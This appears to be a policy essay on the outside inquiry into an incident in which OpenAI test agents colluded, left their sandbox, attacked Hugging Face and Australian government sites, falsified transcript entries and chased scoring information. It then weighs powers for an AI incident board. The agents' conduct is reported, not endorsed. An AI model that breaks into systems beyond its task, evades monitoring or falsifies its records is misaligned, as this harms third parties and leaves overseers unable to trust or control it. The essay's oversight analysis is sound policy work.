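Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist carried out the outside inquiry. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July:

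1. Which models took part, and how was OpenAI using them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, in order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute?

OpenAI requested the last question. It also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, although similar behaviour had appeared in training in May and agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

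The agreement excluded everything else, so the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation or its planned fixes.

### Three visits

The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators started on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with a full copy of the agents' main message channel, which arrived late on the last day. In their draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions.

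On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but offered to publish without it if they could state what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option because assembling the data would take substantial time, and invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August. On that visit they worked out that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30%. It then collected about 1,200 transcripts using a simple search that the investigators could check. The investigators returned on 15 and 16 August.

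The extra data changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified some transcript entries, so an inquiry that ended on schedule would have treated those records as more reliable than they were. OpenAI deserves credit for reopening the inquiry twice, but the investigators could not have forced it to. Their main leverage was that they could state in a published report how much they had not seen.

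The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not search the company's systems themselves. They could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not run it either.

OpenAI stopped all use of the internal model on 25 July and moved the copies to restricted storage. This ruled out reruns like those the UK AI Security Institute used to study Mythos 5, though OpenAI could presumably still let investigators test a copy under strict isolation.

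### Who controlled the report

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. The investigators estimate that this use was worth about $400,000.

OpenAI could not stop the investigators from describing the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove anything else that was not already public. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed emphasis and tone in response.

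The NTSB works under very different terms:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | An NTSB road crash investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to investigate | OpenAI invited them | The board decides |
| Questions | Seven, agreed with the company | Whatever the board thinks bears on the accident |
| Records | What OpenAI supplied, often on request | Any relevant record, by subpoena if necessary |
| The system itself | No access to the main model | The board takes the wreckage and controls testing |
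| Witnesses | Nine researchers who agreed to talk | The board can subpoena testimony |
| The company's management | Excluded | Included, as with Uber's supervision of its operators |
| The company's influence on the text | Feedback on drafts and a right to redact | Comments and proposed findings, but no approval |
| Time | Four weeks, with six days on site | A target of 12 to 24 months |
| Result | Answers to the seven questions | Probable cause and recommendations |

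The comparison overstates the NTSB's powers in one respect, because the board could not read Ford's encrypted modules without Ford's help. It is also a little unfair to compare four weeks of work with a final crash report, since the board's preliminary report on the Katy crash also took about four weeks and gave no cause.

Companies in the NTSB's party system can't publish their own analysis while the board is investigating, as Tesla learned after the Mountain View crash. The OpenAI investigators' published terms included no such restriction, and OpenAI gave its Black Hat presentation on the day they began their second visit.

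### Limits the investigators stated

Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about the weaknesses of their evidence. To check how complete it was, they took 100 random messages between agents and had an AI system look for the author of each. The system traced 93 to a specific action and six more to a likely author, but could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages. With one miss in 100, the true share could be slightly below 95%, so "well over" is a little strong. Many transcripts also lacked parts of an agent's activity, and the investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the total activity.

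At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for larger or subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out.

The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from the moments when an agent saw a clock. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates were accurate enough for a timeline of the week, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first.

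Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the investigators had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which may have made that agent's behaviour look more reasonable than it was.

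GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the idea of countering rogue AI with other AI had been tested in the real world and "came up short". That seems too harsh a verdict on the inquiry, since the investigators say they could not have done it in the time available without AI. Another developer's model could have usefully checked some of the analysis, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to share its transcripts with a competitor.

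The last limitation is the investigators' own incentives, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages were affected.

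They still call the inquiry an "excellent precedent". OpenAI let them in while it was still investigating, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, raised its usual computing limits and made busy staff available. These are good reasons to prefer this inquiry to none, and a company's first experience with outside investigators may influence whether it invites them again. But the precedent is for voluntary access, and a company with more to hide could offer less or refuse.

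### What the reports say about the models

The outside report covers the models' behaviour in much more detail than the company's decisions. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately communicated with one another, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents often wrote that this was outside their task, but such reservations rarely stopped them. A few agents declined to take part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did.

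The two reports differ in emphasis on why the agents attacked. OpenAI's technical report describes them as looking for solutions to their test, while Wijk and colleagues found that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% were primarily seeking information about scoring, and about 30% were primarily seeking solutions or other agents' work. An AI system classified the motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications carefully. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day, also discusses the agents' interest in scoring.

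If the agents were mainly looking for answers, OpenAI could make similar incidents less likely by keeping solutions off the internet. That would help much less if the agents were trying to satisfy a scoring system whose rules they had guessed wrongly.

### What OpenAI says about its own decisions

Almost all the information about OpenAI's conduct comes from its own reports, because the outside inquiry did not cover that conduct. The company had unintentionally given agents impossible tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident. OpenAI had also run the test without the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do. It had not used the monitors that checked models' written reasoning elsewhere.

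It had several warnings:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw unauthorised communication and internet access | The concern did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to unusual agent activity | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |

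Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as OpenAI missing and failing to act on several warnings. OpenAI nearly agrees. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, while the summary says they "should have". The summary also lists weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated warnings as a contributing factor.

These admissions leave out much of what the NTSB would want to know, including why the on-call staff thought the test could continue on 27 June, what information they had, and who approved the restart. In the Tempe investigation, the board used such evidence to trace the crash to Uber's management. An inquiry limited to the seven questions above would have examined Uber's software and its operator, but not the decision to remove the second employee from the car.

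OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and the influence of other agents. The description may be accurate, but it leaves out the decision to resume testing two days after staff had found a serious compromise. A safety board could reasonably have put that decision near the top of its statement of cause, because the models had already broken through one set of controls and stopping the test would have prevented the attack that followed.

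### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Common Dreams reported that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI had called, in the Guardian, for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the new details of the incident scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

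The campaign group Public Citizen, writing in Tech Policy Press, asked Congress to hold hearings and obtain all the relevant reports. It particularly wanted to know what happened between Hugging Face repelling the intrusion and OpenAI noticing it. The outside inquiry could not answer that because it covered only the period up to 13 July, and OpenAI received its alert on 19 July. OpenAI's report covers those days, including how agents gained control of one of its research clusters, but no outside investigator has published a check of that part of the report.

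OpenAI says the incident "should never have occurred" and was a warning to the whole industry. It also says it paused some training, isolated its tests more strictly and extended its monitoring. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would apply to a decision like the one of 27 June if the alert were classed as severe enough.

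The company also argues that its products are much safer than the models in the test. In later experiments, it found that the instructions and software it uses for customers could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It adds that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI ran the tests after the event, and the outside inquiry did not examine them. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so monitors that detect this incident may do worse on the next one. OpenAI chose the repairs and reported on their progress itself, with no outside body to classify its response, as the NTSB would.

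### Attorneys general and the Senate

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had broken state consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve all records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

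By then OpenAI had wiped some of the compromised machines and begun rebuilding others. It had to remove the agents' access, and it says it preserved some of the files they had left. But no outside investigator helped decide what to keep.

In September, members of a Senate homeland security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that senators from both parties sent separate questions. One of them, the Republican Josh Hawley, opened an investigation and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026).

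Hawley was therefore asking about the company decisions that the outside inquiry had left out. But he has already called those decisions reckless, so his investigation is not a no-fault one, and the Alabama inquiry is about whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI's staff have good reason to consult a lawyer before answering either.

### The late notice to Australia

A separate breach raised the question of how soon a company must tell its victims. According to Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website of healthcare statistics on 18 June. It obtained data that was not yet public but did not reach individuals' medical records. Gibson (2026) reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI discovered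 the June breaches in August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September and complained that his government had waited almost three months to hear of it. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done until August, which was a failure of monitoring. It then took weeks to tell the government, which is harder to excuse. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and accepted that it should have notified the government promptly (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

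Three days later, OpenAI disclosed a breach of another Australian agency (ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). An Australian inquiry has also questioned the company, which admitted that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

OpenAI also changed its view of the Hugging Face incident. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updates as it learns more, that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. It now attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to unacceptable strategies when their tasks were hard, and says this remains the most severe case it has identified.

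The outside investigators wanted to know whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and had listed that question in an earlier proposal for such inquiries, but their agreement with OpenAI did not include it. The period they could examine began eight days after the Australian breach of 18 June.

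## What powers and independence an AI incident board would need

OpenAI set the limits of the outside inquiry into its July incident. A public board could set the limits of its own inquiries only if a law gave it that power. The law would also have to specify how the board learns of incidents, what it can demand from a company, what courts may do with its findings and who can dismiss its members.

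### Hearing about incidents

An aircraft's operator must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident. It must do the same for certain other events, such as a flight control failure or a fire in flight, even if no one is hurt. The regulation lists these events, so the operator doesn't have to judge how bad things could have been.

California's SB 53, the first state law of its kind on the most capable AI models, ties reporting much more closely to actual harm. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so breaking into one company and copying some of its data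 falls far below the threshold.

Another category in SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Developers need not report this if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could dispute whether this exclusion applies. But the state would still have had to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

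Other rules have different triggers and deadlines. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The fourth column below shows when a report would have been due if each rule had covered that discovery.

| Rule | Main triggers | Deadline | Due, counting from 5 July | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, some deception of the developer | 15 days | 20 July | In force since January 2026 |
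| New York, RAISE Act | Much like California's | 72 hours | 8 July | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | 20 July | Original start date August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | As in Article 73, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days for such a breach | 10 July | Duty to report since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
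| AI Incident Reporting Act | Evading human oversight, theft of a model, other dangerous capabilities | 7 days | 12 July | Bill in Congress |

California's report would have arrived four days after Hugging Face itself announced the breach. New York's would have arrived the day after OpenAI resumed testing, when an official could still have asked why it resumed.

Article 73 is a poor fit for this kind of event because it concerns systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring and medical devices. The European Commission also proposed in November 2025 to postpone most of the rules for such systems to December 2027 or later. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are more relevant, because they apply to the developers of the most powerful models and the code of practice names cyberattacks. Signing the code is voluntary, but the law itself requires these developers to report serious incidents without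 undue delay.

When a reporting deadline starts matters more than how long it is. Under the seven-day rule, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 July if the clock had started with the security alert of 27 June. But on-call staff had decided that the test didn't need to stop, and a company that has judged an alert harmless will not think it has discovered an incident. A list of observable events that must be reported, as in aviation, would depend less on the company's judgement. For AI agents, the list might include leaving a test environment, entering an outside system without permission and falsifying a log.

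A reporting deadline does not help if the company does not know what its agents have done. OpenAI did not learn of the June breach in Australia until August. A duty to report could even reward a company for monitoring its agents less, because it would find fewer incidents to report. Ford similarly had few crashes to report to NHTSA because its telematics were limited. A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor.

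Victims should also be able to report incidents, since Hugging Face found the July intrusion before OpenAI did. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senator Mark Warner, would let companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers report suspected incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. NIST would attach all reports about the same incident to a single identifier, which would help when 180 offices report the same flaw. But reporting would be voluntary, and companies have little reason to report incidents that embarrass them.

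Aviation gives people a reason to report near misses. In 1976 NASA took over the collection of confidential reports from pilots and others, because they were reluctant to confess mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. Accidents and crimes do not qualify. An equivalent for AI could protect an engineer who reports that a test nearly got out of control, though in a small team readers may still be able to work out who wrote a report without names.

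An AI board would also need access to the full incident reports. California's go to the governor's emergency office and not to the public, and from 2027 the office must publish only anonymised summaries. Without the full reports, the board could not answer KQED's question about how often models had escaped at companies "that decided not to mention it".

### Taking the evidence and running the model

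Investigators have to get to the evidence of an incident before somebody cleans it up. Aircraft operators must preserve the wreckage and all related records until the NTSB takes them over. They may move wreckage to free people or protect the public, but should first photograph or sketch its position if they can. OpenAI faced a similar conflict between safety and preserving evidence when it wiped compromised machines to remove its agents' access. A rule modelled on aviation's would let a company do this if it copied the disks first.

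Under a version of the rule in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider has to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later analysis of an incident's causes. In the United States, a House bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. The state attorneys general did not tell OpenAI to keep its records until more than two weeks after the attack became public.

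Besides logs, investigators need the materials to rerun an agent: its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves), the code connecting it to its tools, its instructions and a copy of its surroundings. A developer may object that keeping a model that attacked another company is dangerous. One option is to move the copies to restricted storage, as OpenAI did with its internal model, although the outside investigators could not run it there.

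Investigators could test such a model in three ways. The developer could give the board the weights, run tests that the board specifies, or let the board's staff run tests on the developer's own isolated machines.

Warner's bill would do the first, though before a model's release and for another purpose. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) the weights and the software needed to run them at least 21 days before releasing a model, or pay at least $100,000 a day. The NSA is used to guarding secrets, but an extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. The rule would also not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one responsible for most of the July attack.

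The second option is the safest for the developer, but it would leave investigators as dependent on the company as the NTSB was with the Ford modules. The third seems best. The UK AI Security Institute's reruns of Mythos 5 show how much investigators can learn from such access. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a general-purpose model, through an interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. However, the AI Office is a regulator that can fine the developer, so its access is not part of a no-blame investigation.

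METR and Redwood had free use of a model from the company they were investigating. A board would need its own computing budget and, preferably, another developer's model.

An AI board would need subpoena power like the NTSB's to get evidence that nobody volunteers. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a bill by Senator Ed Markey would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with the power to subpoena witnesses. Such a power must also cover the cloud providers, tool suppliers and deployers whose records show part of what happened.

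The board may be unable to obtain evidence held in another country. Under ICAO's Annex 13, the state where an aircraft accident occurs normally leads the investigation, and the state where the aircraft was designed may take part. If governments applied this rule to AI, Australia would lead an investigation of the breach of its health statistics site, even though nearly all the evidence about the agent was in the United States. It would probably work better if the country with the evidence led and the victim's country had a right to take part. No treaty provides for either arrangement for AI incidents.

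### Trade secrets and lawsuits

A developer can reasonably refuse to have its training methods published, and a board that leaked them would soon meet resistance. OpenAI addressed this by keeping the right to redact the outside investigators' report. The NTSB's statute instead leaves the decision to a public agency, the NTSB itself, which must generally protect trade secrets but may disclose one to protect health and safety after giving the company notice and a chance to comment.

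That is a better arrangement for AI too, because it separates trade secrets from embarrassing facts, both of which a company may want to hide. The public rarely needs to know exactly how a model was trained to understand an incident. The fact that staff restarted a test after a serious compromise is embarrassing but not a trade secret. Some of the agents' written reasoning will fall in between, because a competitor might learn from it how the model works. Somebody with no stake in the company should decide how much of it to publish.

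A company might also hold back because it fears being sued. Johnson quotes Markey's bill as saying the board would work "without assigning legal fault or liability". This would restrict the board, but it would not by itself stop a plaintiff from showing the board's report to a jury. American law separately bars the NTSB's reports from suits for damages, though courts can admit its investigators' factual reports.

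An AI law could copy that division, but the line between fact and conclusion is harder to draw for AI. It is a fact that an agent paid a deposit, but a finding that it would have paid in 12 of 200 reruns comes from an experiment whose design involved many choices, and a company will call it analysis. The law should treat experimental results as facts, provided the board publishes its method so that both sides' experts can challenge it. Otherwise victims' families would have to pay for reruns of a model that only the defendant can run.

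Another question is whether prosecutors may see what staff tell investigators. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested making developers criminally liable when their AI agents hack, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). If Congress did this, engineers would have much more to fear from an interview, and Congress would need rules like Annex 13's on when a court may obtain witness statements.

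### Who can stop an investigation

The NTSB began work in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. It made its own findings but relied on the department for money and administrative support, and its work included criticising the department's regulators. Congress separated the board from the department in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which took effect in 1975. Congress wrote in the act that no agency could do such work unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency.

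The president appoints the NTSB's five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and at most three may belong to the same party. The board sends its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time, so lawmakers can see what it asked for. By statute, the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

That last protection has become doubtful. President Trump removed the board's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued, saying the White House had given no such cause. That month the Supreme Court let the president keep members of two other independent boards out of office while their lawsuits continued. It reasoned that he may remove officials who exercise executive power on his behalf, with narrow exceptions. The Court has since heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, a direct challenge to the 1935 precedent on which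 such protections rest.

A safety board that can compel testimony exercises some executive power, though it can plausibly argue that it exercises hardly any, since it writes no rules and punishes nobody. Anyone designing a new board would be unwise to depend on a court accepting that argument.

They could instead make removing members less useful. If career staff can open an investigation and must publish the factual record by a fixed date, a president who dismisses a member can influence the statement of cause but can't easily suppress the facts. The NTSB kept working after Brown's removal because it had other members and a permanent staff. A serious objection to such independence is that voters can't hold officials to account if nobody they elect can dismiss them, though this has less force for a board whose recommendations anyone may refuse.

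### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. In 2021, after Russian hackers used software from the company SolarWinds to get into federal agencies, President Biden ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. Its members were senior officials and experts from private companies, who served part-time and kept their other jobs.

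The board resembled the NTSB mostly in its name and its no-blame approach. It existed under an executive order, so no statute protected it. It was part of a department that was itself responsible for federal cybersecurity, and it could not subpoena anyone. The president had ordered it to start with the SolarWinds intrusion, but it instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software.

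Its best work was an April 2024 report on how hackers linked to China had read the email of senior American officials, including the Commerce Secretary, through Microsoft's online service. The board found that Microsoft could and should have prevented the intrusion, and that the company's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers might have stolen a crucial key, then learned that it had no evidence for that explanation. It corrected the statement only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked when it would. In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

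So a board without subpoena power can criticise a very large company and get a response. But Microsoft had chosen to cooperate, and it sells a great deal to the government whose email it had failed to protect. A company with less to lose could have refused to cooperate. The board's deputy chair worked for Google, a competitor of Microsoft, so another member took her place for the review. That was the right way to handle the conflict, but a board of part-time industry experts will face the same problem in nearly every case.

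Congress had noticed the weaknesses before then. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a January 2024 hearing on the board's "expectations, outcomes, and enduring questions". In January 2025, within a day or so of the change of administration, the Department of Homeland Security removed everyone from its advisory committees, including this board. The board had been investigating how a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone companies. Its seats were still vacant in late 2026, so the body best placed to investigate had no members when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

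One board is limited evidence about what makes such bodies work. Still, the department undermined the Salt Typhoon inquiry by dismissing the board's members, which it could do without asking Congress. The usual explanations for a weak investigation, that the investigators ran out of evidence or the companies outmanoeuvred them, do not apply here.

### The bills in Congress

Markey's bill would fix several of these weaknesses. It would establish a board by statute, with five confirmed members serving five-year terms, like the NTSB's, and the board would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. Most of the other proposals would improve how information reaches the government without creating a body to investigate incidents.

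| Proposal | Who would act | What it covers | Main powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Markey) | Five members, at most three from one party | Hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, near misses, gaps in regulation | Subpoena witnesses, publish assessments | Introduced in September 2026 |
| AI Risk Board (Warner) | NIST, with members from five agencies and outside experts, for terms of up to three years | Dangerous capabilities of the most powerful models | Develop evaluations and best practices | Senate bill, 2026 |
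| AI Incident Reporting Act | Department of Commerce | Evasion of oversight or shutdown, theft of weights, capabilities for attacks on infrastructure | Receive reports within 7 days, tell Congress of the gravest within 48 hours | Introduced on 25 June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Serious incidents at the largest developers | Require reports and preserved records, order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee in July 2026 |

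Under the reporting bill, companies could file a first report and add to it as they learned more, according to the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. This suits incidents like OpenAI's, which the company came to understand only gradually. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) gives the bill's date.

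The Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that cost at least $100 million in computing to develop, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Penalties could reach $20 million a day. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9917 (119th)* (2026) appears to list the same bill, and shows that it was referred to the House Committee on Homeland Security the day it was introduced.

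Those penalties and shutdown powers would make the bill's reports hard to ignore, but the officials who received a company's forensic records could also switch off its product. A company in that position will report what it must and have its lawyers write anything further. This is why aviation sends pilots' reports of their own mistakes to NASA rather than to the regulator. Congress could likewise give the power to collect records and the power to shut down products to different bodies.

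Under Markey's bill, the board would have to decide whether Hugging Face, a private company, counts as critical infrastructure. If it doesn't, the attack that did most to prompt the bill might qualify only as a near miss, or as evidence of a weakness in the AI supply chain, which the board could also study. An agent that paid £2,400 to a fraudster would not qualify at all. The board would also coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce, who has an interest in the success of American AI companies, and the NTSB's history is a reason to watch that link closely.

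The AI Risk Board proposed in Senator Warner's U.S. Senate bill would have no duty to investigate incidents, and its members would include experts employed by AI developers. They would have to disclose their financial ties and stay out of votes that directly benefited them or their employers. These rules are a reasonable safeguard for writing best practices, but if the board had to decide why a particular company's agent did harm, they would probably leave too few members who were both expert and free to vote.

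A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Arnold and Llerena's call in the Guardian for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies is the most ambitious of these ideas, but it is not a bill.

On 19 November, another bipartisan group published an outline for a broader law, the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would require the leading developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. It would also impose civil penalties, give the government emergency authority to stop dangerous models and let states adopt stronger rules. Its sponsors were still consulting on the text.

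None of these bills was close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of them would have required incident reports and outside audits. Bills that have not passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses. At a House hearing on 2 December they promised investigations and new constraints on AI companies, but a bill would still need the president's signature.

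### The case against a board

One objection is that AI incidents have too little in common. A car crash, a chatbot's medical advice and an attack on a server leave hardly any of the same kinds of evidence, and a board that covered all of them might investigate none of them well. The NTSB's work partly answers this objection, because it uses different specialists for aircraft, ships and pipelines but follows the same sequence of facts, findings and recommendations. Reruns and comparisons across many copies of a model would also be useful in most cases where an AI agent did harm. But the NTSB grew out of an aviation board with decades of experience in one kind of accident. A new board should probably start with incidents in which agents act outside their instructions, leave vehicles to the NTSB, and expand if its methods work.

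Some incidents also involve attackers, who can learn from the published report. A report on how hidden text made an agent pay a stranger is close to a set of instructions for repeating the attack, whereas a crash report that explains how a barrier failed doesn't help anyone cause another crash. The Cyber Safety Review Board worked on cases involving attackers and still published useful findings. An AI incident board could withhold technical details until companies have fixed the flaw, as security researchers commonly do. It would also need an arrangement like the NTSB's for referring deliberate acts to the police.

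The shortage of experts is harder to solve. The people who best understand these models mostly work for a few companies, which pay far more than a government can, and a board that borrowed them would also take on their conflicts of interest. Crash investigators already use companies' engineers through the party system, but this works badly when nobody else understands the evidence, as in San Antonio.

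Government can hire some skilled investigators of its own, as the UK AI Security Institute's investigation of Mythos 5 shows. But the institute was investigating a test it had been running itself, so the case doesn't show that a government body can be neutral. Barring investigators from going straight to a job at the company they investigated would help with neutrality but make recruitment even harder.

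Critics of the AI companies have the opposite worry, that a no-fault board would shield the companies. A company could cite a pending investigation as a reason to say nothing for two years, then point to a report that blames nobody. The long silence is a real risk, because the NTSB's own rules stop parties to an investigation from publishing their analysis while it is under way. A board can reduce that risk by releasing basic facts within about a month, as the NTSB did after the Katy crash.

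The second part is weaker. Uber and Tesla are unlikely to have felt shielded by the NTSB's statements about them, and the board's work did not prevent criminal charges against drivers or lawsuits against Tesla. A law that made a board's investigation the only one could shield a company, but none of the bills above is reported to do that.

The most common objection in Congress is that existing agencies and laws are enough. At the December hearing, Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, wanted to know where "existing laws are inadequate" before considering new ones. He mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. White reported in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that subcommittee members indicated current legislation may suffice.

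That law fits badly because, as Johnson points out, it requires a specific intent to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the reported cases no human had asked the agent to break in. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, made a stronger case at the hearing. He traced the incidents to human decisions, since people "designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials" and supervised the runs. He argued that the law can require those people to take reasonable care, and that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission could act against companies that deceive consumers.

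Chilson is right that people made the decisions that mattered. But somebody has to find out who they were, what they knew and why their decisions seemed sensible at the time. An agency looking for a deceptive practice has little reason to ask when no consumer was deceived. An enforcement case also usually ends once the company settles. Other developers of driverless cars could learn almost nothing from Cruise's settlement over its false crash report about how to stop a car from dragging a pedestrian.

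Burlison also asked what use a regulation is if it takes two or three years to develop and the technology has changed by then. This objection applies more to detailed rules than to a board, whose power to investigate would not depend on how the models worked. But it does apply to a board that took as long over its reports as the NTSB, because a developer might have retired the model and replaced it several times before the report came out. The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before it has determined the cause, as it did about California's damaged crash barriers, and an AI board would have to do so routinely.

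Congress could also give the work to an existing body with technical staff, most obviously NIST. This is the strongest version of the objection, and it would be quicker and cheaper than starting a new agency. But NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce and writes guidance that companies follow, so its investigators would eventually have to ask whether NIST's own advice had contributed to an incident. The NTSB was in the same position before 1975.
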